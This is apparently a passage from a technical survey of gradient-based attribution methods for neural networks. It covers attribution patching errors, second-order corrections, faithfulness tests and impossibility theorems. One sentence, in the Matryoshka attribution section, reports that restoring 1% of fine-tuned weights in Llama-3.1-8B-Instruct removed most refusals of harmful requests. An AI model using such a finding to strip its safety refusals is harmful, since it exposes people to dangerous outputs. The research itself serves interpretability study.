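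GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, is meant to estimate the effect of changing several components together. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 increases the third token's weight from 0.009 to 0.155, so a difference between $g_1$ and $g_3$ has a larger effect on the gradient, which is no longer close to zero. GIM also treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, and it halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In their example, the input is 3, the query is $4\times3=12$ and the key is $5\times3=15$. The product is 180, but the gradient estimate without the halving is 360.

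At the time, GIM gave the best results on the circuit-finding part of MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside language models. GIM's scores should differ from the effects of patching single components, because it estimates a different quantity.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), Zhang and Wang studied the source of the error in first-order estimates. The largest term these estimates omit is normally $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta=a'-a$ is the change in the component's activation and $H$ contains the output's second derivatives with respect to that activation. This curvature includes the effects of all downstream computation. In three families of models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting the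 estimate with the neuron's own curvature was worse than not correcting it, and produced errors above 750%.

We can compute $H\delta$ without forming the Hessian $H$ by differentiating $\nabla M\cdot\delta$, as in double backpropagation. This takes an extra backward pass for each component. Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, where values near 1 mean that the omitted term is about as large as the estimate.

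In the softmax example, the reliability score is about 3, a clear warning. But the correction raises the predicted fall only from 0.015 to 0.059, far below 0.498. The curvature at the starting point is nearly as uninformative as the slope. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into several steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.488.

The corrections were tested on 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

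| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

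The correction works very well on some tasks, but in Pythia-410M a single correction doubled the error, because the change was too large for a second-order approximation. On factual prompts, most of the error remained even with five steps. Integrated gradients along the path of a single patch should add up to the true effect if the points are close enough together, so an error of 40% is surprising. Perhaps the output changes abruptly somewhere along the path, and five or ten points are too few to capture the change.

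Integrated gradients for every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task, while one correction per head took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. On GPT-2, correcting only components with a reliability score above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. One attention head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. GIM's scores were significantly further from the measured effects than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, as expected given its different aim.

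### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Another approach is to measure some of the errors and use them to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in one GPT-2 example. Most components' errors on the same prompt tended to have the same sign, and a component's error often recurred on other prompts for the same task.

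On a single prompt, their method first measures a representative sample of components. It adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all unmeasured components, then uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. The median works well here because a few very large errors hardly affect it.

With 256 measurements per layer, the method lowered the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time only to measure the components with the largest estimates. For Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

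Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. On factual completion, they reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. On the task with names, the same procedure increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, and it produced no established gain on subject–verb agreement.

### Midpoints, parts and wholes

Taking the gradient at a different point may be enough to improve the estimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study the effect of copying a model's whole state at one location from one run into another. They prove that multiplying the change in state by the gradient halfway between the two states estimates this effect with only third-order error. The curvature terms on the two sides of the midpoint cancel, much as in the midpoint identity for Shapley values. In the softmax example,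 the midpoint is a score of 3 and the predicted fall is 0.271. This is 18 times the ordinary estimate but only a little more than half the true effect.

The second-order error returns if we copy only part of the state, such as its component along a concept direction. If $\Delta$ now stands for the whole change of state and $v$ for the part we copy, the remaining error is $\tfrac12 v^\top H(v-\Delta)$, which is zero for every $H$ only if $v=\Delta$ or $v=0$. We can avoid this error by taking the gradient halfway along the partial change, but then each part needs its own gradient.

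Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that a large measured effect can mislead. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a change add up to the effect of the whole change, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if another has a negative effect. In their example, the state changes by $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(1,1)$, so the whole change has an effect of 1. Copying only the part of the change along the direction halfway between these two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and copying the perpendicular part has an effect of −0.207. The first part has a larger effect than the whole because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the input never changed, not because its direction is a purer version of the concept.

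Training a direction to have a large effect finds such combinations. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last state changed the output three times as much as patching the whole state. Training the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state instead removed most of the excess. Effects measured on an optimised direction therefore need to be compared with the effect of patching the whole state.

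### Reward models and sparse-autoencoder features

Two negative results from 2026 are often relevant to gradient attributions, but neither tests the first-order approximation in isolation. The first concerns reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) scores each component by multiplying its output by the weights of the final layer, which computes the reward. For three pairs of replies per model, Nadaf compared how this score and activation patching ranked 64 components. The average rank correlations for the two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, were −0.256 and −0.027. On one pair, the last feed-forward block in Skywork had the highest score, 5.60 reward units, but almost no measured effect. The first block had the largest measured effect, 30.31 units.

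This linear score counts only what a component adds directly to the final state. It leaves out the component's effects through later layers, which a gradient would include, so early components get low scores. Nadaf explains the low measured effect of late blocks by redundancy, but only the final normalisation comes after the last block and could compensate for a change in it. If the scores measure each component's whole contribution, the choice of baseline is a simpler explanation. A block that adds about 5 units to the reward for both replies has a large contribution relative to zero, but swapping its outputs between the replies changes little.

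The second result comes from Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained small classifiers to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using GPT-2's sparse-autoencoder features. They attributed the classifiers' outputs to 116 features, then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table gives rank correlations between the sizes of the attributions and of the measured effects.

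| Attribution | Linear classifier | Classifier with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.278 |
| Gradient times input | 0.256 | 0.197 |

With the hidden layer, the attributions agreed better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, and their signs did not predict the direction of the effects. The approximation probably wasn't the main problem, because all three attributions are equal and exact for the linear classifier and still correlate only weakly with the measured effects in GPT-2. The likelier reason is that the attributions explain the classifier, while the interventions change GPT-2. Someone who penalises a separate classifier's attributions should therefore not expect the language model's own answers to depend less on the penalised features.

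### Learning which components matter

With enough computation, we can learn the scores by intervening during an optimisation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give every component an adjustable score $S_i$. At each step they choose a random budget $k$ and set

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_i+c_k)}},$$

where the constant $c_k$ makes the values $\alpha_i$ add up to $k$. Each component then outputs a mixture, with a share $\alpha_i$ of its normal value and a share $1-\alpha_i$ of its value from the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the budget varies, the scores learn an order in which to add components.

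The gradient in the method's first step is proportional to gradient times input, computed at the mixed activations with the other prompt as the baseline. Averaging one step over all budgets gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps can correct these initial scores because the loss depends on what the model does when many components change together. Arora and colleagues found that their ranking differed from those of weak gradient methods mainly in feed-forward blocks, and much less in attention heads.

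On the MIB leaderboard, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The measure averages the share of the model's original preference that the selected components restore, and this share has no upper limit. A score of 5.6 means the selections favoured the right answer far more strongly than the complete model did, not that the method was nearly three times as accurate as the runner-up. Arora and colleagues point out this weakness and add a measure that counts only how often a small selection keeps the right answer. On that measure, their method was either the best or close behind integrated gradients.

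They also scored the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights. Restoring 1% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their earlier values removed most refusals of harmful requests and lowered the model's instruction-following score only from 74.7 to 71.7. Choosing the 1% with expected gradients instead lowered that score to 47.5.

### Using the corrections in training

These methods analyse finished models. To put one of them in a training loss, we also need its derivative with respect to the model's weights.

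| Method | Predicted change in the softmax example (true value −0.498) | Use in a training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.015 | Yes, with double backpropagation |
| Recomputing the softmax, as in AtP\* | −0.498 | Yes, with double backpropagation |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −0.271 | Yes, with double backpropagation |
| One second-order correction | −0.059 | Possible, but needs third derivatives |
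| Five second-order steps | −0.488 | Possible, with about five times the computation |

Recomputing the softmax also helps in training, because a model penalised on the plain estimate can lower it by saturating the attention further. For example, the estimated effect of setting an attention score to 0 falls from 0.015 to 0.0005 when the score rises from 6 to 10, while the true effect stays at about 0.5. Recomputing the softmax gives the true effect in both cases.

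The second-order corrections are less practical. Training on them requires third derivatives. Standard fast attention kernels provide only first derivatives, and newer ones add second derivatives. In a network made only of ReLUs and linear layers, the correction is zero almost everywhere. AtP\*'s remedy for cancelling effects is differentiable almost everywhere, but software would have to record a backward pass for every layer. GIM's altered backward pass is also differentiable, but its result is not the derivative of the model's actual output.

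Corrections from exact measurements would usually enter the loss as constants, so they would change the size of a penalty without supplying the missing part of its derivative. They would also go out of date as the weights changed. Matryoshka attribution needs its own optimisation, so recomputing scores at every training step would be impractical. Arora and colleagues suggest training the model and the scores together instead.

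For a few components, a loss can include the measured effect directly, just as it can include a deletion effect. This usually takes less computation than a second-order correction. But a more accurate attribution isn't always a better training signal. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy, gradient times input worked and the shuffle penalty failed, even though the penalty measures the effect of a real change.

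### When the estimate is reliable

First-order estimates work best for individual neurons scored after their activation function. Kramár and colleagues chose this point because the output is then a more nearly linear function of the neuron's value. Zhang and Wang's results support the choice. Their correction removed 56% to 67% of the error for neurons scored before the activation function but only 2% to 7% for neurons scored after it, which they attribute to the estimate already being nearly linear there. This seems to conflict with their claim that a neuron's own curvature hardly matters, since the two cases differ only in whether the path to the output includes the activation function. First-order estimates work poorly for queries and keys unless the method recomputes the softmax.

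The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang counted how many neurons per layer they had to measure in Gemma-2-9B, starting with those with the largest estimates, to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. They needed 32 measurements for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for the task with names and 5,664 for factual completion, in layers with up to 14,336 neurons.

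A change is small enough for a first-order estimate if the slope stays about the same between the two activations. The reliability score is a better guide to this than the length of the change alone. On Pythia-410M, a reliability threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but about two thirds of those it flagged were false alarms. Zhang and Wang report much better detection once they exclude the quarter of components with the smallest changes.

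Estimates are not consistently better in later layers, even though less of the network follows them. In Pythia-410M, the reliability scores were worst in layers 11 to 15 of 24, where the circuit for the task with names is located. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimates and measurements in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching increasingly underestimated effects in later layers, and when the instruction named a different direction, it predicted a large positive effect where the measured one was negative.

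An estimate that is accurate at first can become unreliable during training, because the penalty changes the model's curvature. A practical safeguard is to patch a small random sample of the penalised components every few hundred steps and compare the measured effects with the estimates.

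## Tests and theorems about faithfulness

We can check a gradient-based score for an activation inside a network by replacing the activation and rerunning the later layers. Checking an attribution to the inputs is harder because there is no agreed way to remove a pixel or a word, and nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. Researchers have developed several indirect tests, and others have proved limits on what any attribution can reveal.

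### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the model's output as we remove features in order of attribution, highest first. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. Tests on text often use two simpler measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) defines comprehensiveness as the fall in output when we remove the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency as the fall when we keep only those tokens.

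These curves depend only on the order of the features. In the toy bird classifier, gradient times input gives 4 to the body and 5 to the water, and the Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.5. Both methods rank the water first, so their curves are identical, although the scores add up to 9 for gradient times input and 6 for the Shapley values. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) points out this weakness. The attribution it proposes was on average only 0.44% ahead of its rivals on three ranking tests, but about 47 times more stable than the next-best method under small changes to the image. A training penalty acts on the size of each score, so a good deletion curve is not enough to show that an attribution is suitable for training.

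Infidelity does measure size. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict when we perturb the input and the actual change.

| Features deleted | True fall in output | Predicted by gradient times input | Predicted by the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Water | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 6 | 9 | 6 |

If the three deletions count equally, gradient times input has an infidelity of 3 and the Shapley value has 1.5. If we delete only one feature at a time, the figures are 0 and 2.25, and the ranking reverses. An infidelity score is therefore only meaningful together with the perturbations used to compute it.

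Even similar tests can rank attribution methods differently. Myana and colleagues compared six methods on MobileNetV4, an image network. Guided integrated gradients, which follow a path that avoids large gradients, came second on the insertion test and last on the deletion test.

The most common objection to deletion tests is that a half-deleted photograph is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the network has lost evidence it was using or because it was not trained on images with grey patches, and the deletion curve does not separate these causes.

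### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a way around this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour in all the training and test images, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked pixels, a fall in accuracy means that the replacement removed information. Accuracy fell no more when they removed pixels ranked highest by the bare gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation than when they removed random pixels. Averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of each image worked much better. They did not test gradient times input.

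Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images but changes the model under study. Suppose a Waterbirds classifier uses only the water, and a perfectly faithful attribution ranks the water pixels first. After we blank those pixels and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the bird instead and stay accurate. The attribution would fail the test even though it described the original classifier correctly. Retraining measures how much information about the label is in the pixels, which can differ from what a particular network used, especially when features are redundant.

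Shah and colleagues (2021) used a variant of this test in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They trained one new network on the pixels with the largest gradients and another on those with the smallest. The largest gradients consistently marked the more informative pixels in networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the input, but often failed to in ordinary networks.

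Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image contained a digit and a block that carried no information about the label, one above the other in random order. The gradients often highlighted the block as well as the digit. They stopped highlighting the block when the digit always appeared in the same place. The study tested the gradient alone, but multiplying it by the input would probably not have helped, because the block contained bright pixels too.

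Planted shortcuts, such as the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, also provide a known answer, as long as a behavioural test first confirms that the network uses the shortcut. An attribution method that misses an obvious planted shortcut is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. Finding the planted shortcut is weaker evidence than missing it, because a small change in the test's design can turn a pass into a failure, as the effect of position in Shah and colleagues' experiment shows.

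### Randomising the weights

An attribution that stays the same when the model's weights change cannot describe what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output downwards, and comparing the attribution maps before and after. In a second test, also described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they compared the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a normally trained network.

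The original study tested both the bare gradient and gradient times input. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, the bare gradient's map changed greatly when the weights changed. With gradient times input, the outline of the bird in the picture always stayed visible, and integrated gradients gave very similar results. The map from guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same weakness in gradient times input, which still showed the shape of a handwritten 3 when the network had been fitted to randomised data.

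Multiplying by the input is enough to explain the outline. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (value 1), the rest are black (value 0), and two networks have gradients that are independent random noise. The sizes of their gradients are uncorrelated, but after multiplication by the pixels, the sizes of the scores have a correlation of about 0.58, because both maps are zero wherever the image is black. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, and every method that used unmodified gradients then responded to the random weights.

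This result is therefore only weak evidence against gradient times input as an estimate of deletion effects. With a baseline of zero, deleting a black pixel has no effect in any network, so a score of zero is correct. Visual impressions of a map can mislead, since a sharp outline of a bird may come from the photograph alone.

Passing the test also proves little, because any noise that depends on the weights would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. The researchers put two objects in each image, trained one model to recognise the first object and another to recognise the second, and compared the maps with those of a random model. Guided backpropagation also highlighted the correct object and passed on these images, so the test was no reason to prefer the bare gradient.

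### Comparisons on language models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in two popular tests for text. Both tests scale each word's score to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each word with that probability and replaces the embeddings of the dropped words with zeros. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more of the text, which helps the model reproduce its original prediction. The table shows results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B.

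| Attribution | Words kept, on average | Sufficiency score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Bare gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat gradient times input by more than half, but only because they kept four times as many words. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all the scores for a text to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81 and 0.09 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average from 0.45 to 0.6 and leaves the order unchanged. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

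They applied the corrected tests to Llama and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Each cell below gives one average per model, and higher is better in both columns.

| Attribution | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.493 |
| Bare gradient | 0.500 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 and 0.458 | 0.864 and 0.499 |
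| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 and 0.454 | 0.919 and 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |

Gradient times input was the only method to rank in the top three on the first test for both models. On the second, it beat random scores for one model and fell slightly short of them for the other. On short film-review snippets, it did worse than random for both. For the model with the larger scores, nearly all of Grad-ELLM's lead on the second test comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM and gradient times input both average 0.55.

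Most methods did better than random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. The corrected tests still replace words with zeros, which the models were never trained on.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid zeros by averaging over the alternatives to a token. Their score compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. They compute the second probability by trying every token in the vocabulary in that position and weighting each result by how likely the model considers that token in context. They report that this score was usually better than, or about as good as, gradient times input and four other methods on six small language models. But they used only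 seven prompts, and one attribution requires running the model once for every vocabulary entry at every position, which is far too slow for a training loop.

### A theorem about complete attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular attributions can do no better than guessing about a model's behaviour near an input. The theorem covers every attribution with two properties:

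- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if there are many baselines.
- It is linear, in the sense that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and the marginal version of the Shapley value have both properties. The theorem also covers expected gradients, which are averages of integrated gradients.

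Suppose we want to know whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases slightly. The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must give feature $j$ a value outside the small interval around $x_j$ that we are asking about, at least some of the time. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. For any rule that turns the attribution into an answer, the theorem then gives

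$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Here, specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, of correctly answering "rises", and sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, of correctly answering "falls". A coin toss gives one half for each, and always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. No rule can make their sum exceed 1.

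Functions of one feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input $x=2$, and consider the interval from 1 to 3.

| Model | Behaviour between 1 and 3 | Any complete attribution | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x-1\rvert-1$ | Rises | 0 | 2 |
| $1-\lvert x-1\rvert$ | Falls | 0 | −2 |
| $0$ | Flat | 0 | 0 |

All three functions are zero at both 0 and 2. With only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the difference between these outputs, so the score is zero for all three models. The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour near the input, then changes the function farther away to give the attribution any chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

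The theorem does not cover gradient times input, because gradient times input is not complete in general. It is complete in ReLU networks without biases, but those networks violate the richness assumption. Doubling their input doubles their output, so with one feature the output is a straight line on each side of zero and cannot have any of the bends in the table.

But gradient times input doesn't determine the effect of deleting a feature, that is, setting it to zero. In the first row it gives 2, although setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged. It also gives 2 for the function $x$, where the deletion effect is 2. In a rich class of models, the slope at one point is compatible with any deletion effect, whereas a complete attribution of a one-feature model equals the deletion effect by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient alone reliably detects whether a model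 responds to small enough changes in a feature. Gradient times input contains the same information unless the feature's value is zero.

The theorem concerns the attribution for a single example, whereas a penalty applies to many examples. If a penalty makes integrated gradients zero for a one-feature model at every training input, the output at all those inputs equals the output at the baseline. The first function in the table would not meet this condition, because its attribution at $x=1$ is −1. The output can still change between training inputs, as it can with a gradient penalty.

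A worst case over all possible models may also be too pessimistic about trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the functions $ax^n-x$ with a random coefficient $a$, and found that for some baselines any complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. The bare gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter much by themselves, so they are weaker evidence about attributions to whole regions.

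### Measuring the answer directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, we can try $n$ random values of the feature and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and we want to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. They prove that such a test never raises a false alarm and detects the effect with a probability of at least

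$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features we vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

Direct measurement is a good way to audit a finished model for a few suspected shortcuts. During training, it is practical for one feature or concept direction at a time, but not for thousands of pixels in all their combinations. For those, a gradient gives a rough estimate that takes little compute but needs occasional checking against direct measurements.

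### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which applies when two features are strongly correlated. No ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable when we retrain the model, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and has nothing to do with scores adding up. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients have both.)

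The proof takes only a few lines. If two features carry the same information, training can produce a model that relies mainly on the first or an equally good model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other, so it changes with the random seed and is not stable. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean.

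In the linear bird classifier, where every waterbird picture has $b=w=1$, the weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ give the same score on the training pictures. Gradient times input attributes 0.9 to the body in the first model and 0.1 in the second, and both attributions are correct.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. The size of the effect depends on the type of model. In their idealised analysis of gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees, whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to choose receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The ratio is more than five at $\rho=0.9$. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduced reversals to below 1%, and reporting a tie between features that cannot be separated.

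An average over 25 models describes the dataset better than any one model, but someone who deploys a single model needs to know what that model does. The result also concerns importance over a whole dataset, not the explanation of one prediction. The same freedom helps attribution penalties, because it lets them move weight from the water to the bird without raising the task loss.

### Training for smoother gradients

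Another approach is to change the model so that its gradients are more informative. The error of gradient times input comes from curvature between the input and the baseline, so a model with less curvature has more accurate scores. Several training methods reduce curvature or the gradient itself near the training examples.

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs with small changes chosen to raise the loss. Adding random noise to the inputs is simpler and acts roughly like a weak gradient penalty on all features at once. Similarly, adding noise along a concept direction penalises reliance on that concept.

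It is also possible to look for flat minima, meaning weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. Flatness in the weights is related to smoothness in the inputs because the first layer multiplies the two. If that layer computes $Wx$, then

$$W(x+\delta)=\Bigl(W+\frac{W\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Bigr)x ,$$

so every small change $\delta$ to the input has the same effect as a particular small change to the weights. A network that tolerates all small weight changes must tolerate these too. Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this kind of argument to the curvature of the loss, under idealised assumptions about training near convergence. They conclude that a large learning rate, which is known to steer training towards flat minima, should also make gradient attributions more stable.

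They tested this on Imagenette by searching for small changes to an image that altered the direction of its gradient map as much as possible while leaving the predictions nearly unchanged. A sensitivity of 0 means the direction did not change, and 2 means it reversed.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
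| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Search for flat minima | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The large learning rate gave almost as high an accuracy as the gradient penalty and added no time per step. Only smoother activations lowered accuracy by several points, and only in the vision transformer. However, these networks were trained without pretraining on a small dataset, where almost any regularisation helps. On larger datasets, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

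Stable attribution maps can also be unfaithful. After Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the activation functions in a trained ResNet-50, the network could only guess, yet its maps were stable, with a sensitivity of 0.00. The sensitivity test also covered only small changes to the image, whereas deleting a feature is a large change. Lower sensitivity makes it more plausible that gradient times input predicts the effects of deletion, but researchers would still have to measure those effects.

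The benefit did not carry over to attention-based attributions. Large learning rates made the vision transformer's attention more concentrated, and concentrated attention can shift further when the image changes. Replacing softmax attention with a form whose weights need not sum to one restored the benefit, but such a network cannot reuse pretrained weights.

### Training the model to handle absence

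Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, argues that smoother gradients address only half of the problem. Its paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the intervention must produce states that occurred in the model's training (validity).

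Gradients fail the agreement criterion unless training has made the model nearly linear over the changes people care about. Replacing parts of the input with zeros or random words fails the validity criterion, because the output then reflects how the model extrapolates to strange inputs. Madsen and colleagues argue only that ordinary training does not guarantee correct attributions, which leaves open that some are correct.

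Their remedy is to train the model on missing inputs from the start. Steerling-8B, their 8-billion-parameter language model, learns by filling in words that a mask symbol has replaced, so the mask acquires the meaning "no information here". A word's attribution is how much the output's logit falls when the mask replaces that word. The model also passes its activations through a layer of named concepts whose contributions, plus a remainder, add up exactly to each logit.

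Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. In their experiments at smaller scales, the concept layer caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant as the model grew. So this design appears to reduce efficiency only modestly, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

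A trained mask gives a well-defined measure of how much a model's output changes when part of the input is hidden. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "a delight", a model that has learned to fill in gaps can guess the tone when either phrase is masked, so both would get low scores, as redundant features do with any deletion effect. When words interact, their individual scores also do not predict the effect of masking them together, so agreement has to be tested separately for groups.

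Gradient times input can use the mask's embedding as its baseline instead of zero. It then estimates the effect of masking an input, a change the model has been trained to handle. This makes the estimate more valid, but it still uses only the slope at the original input, so its agreement with the actual effect of masking has to be measured.
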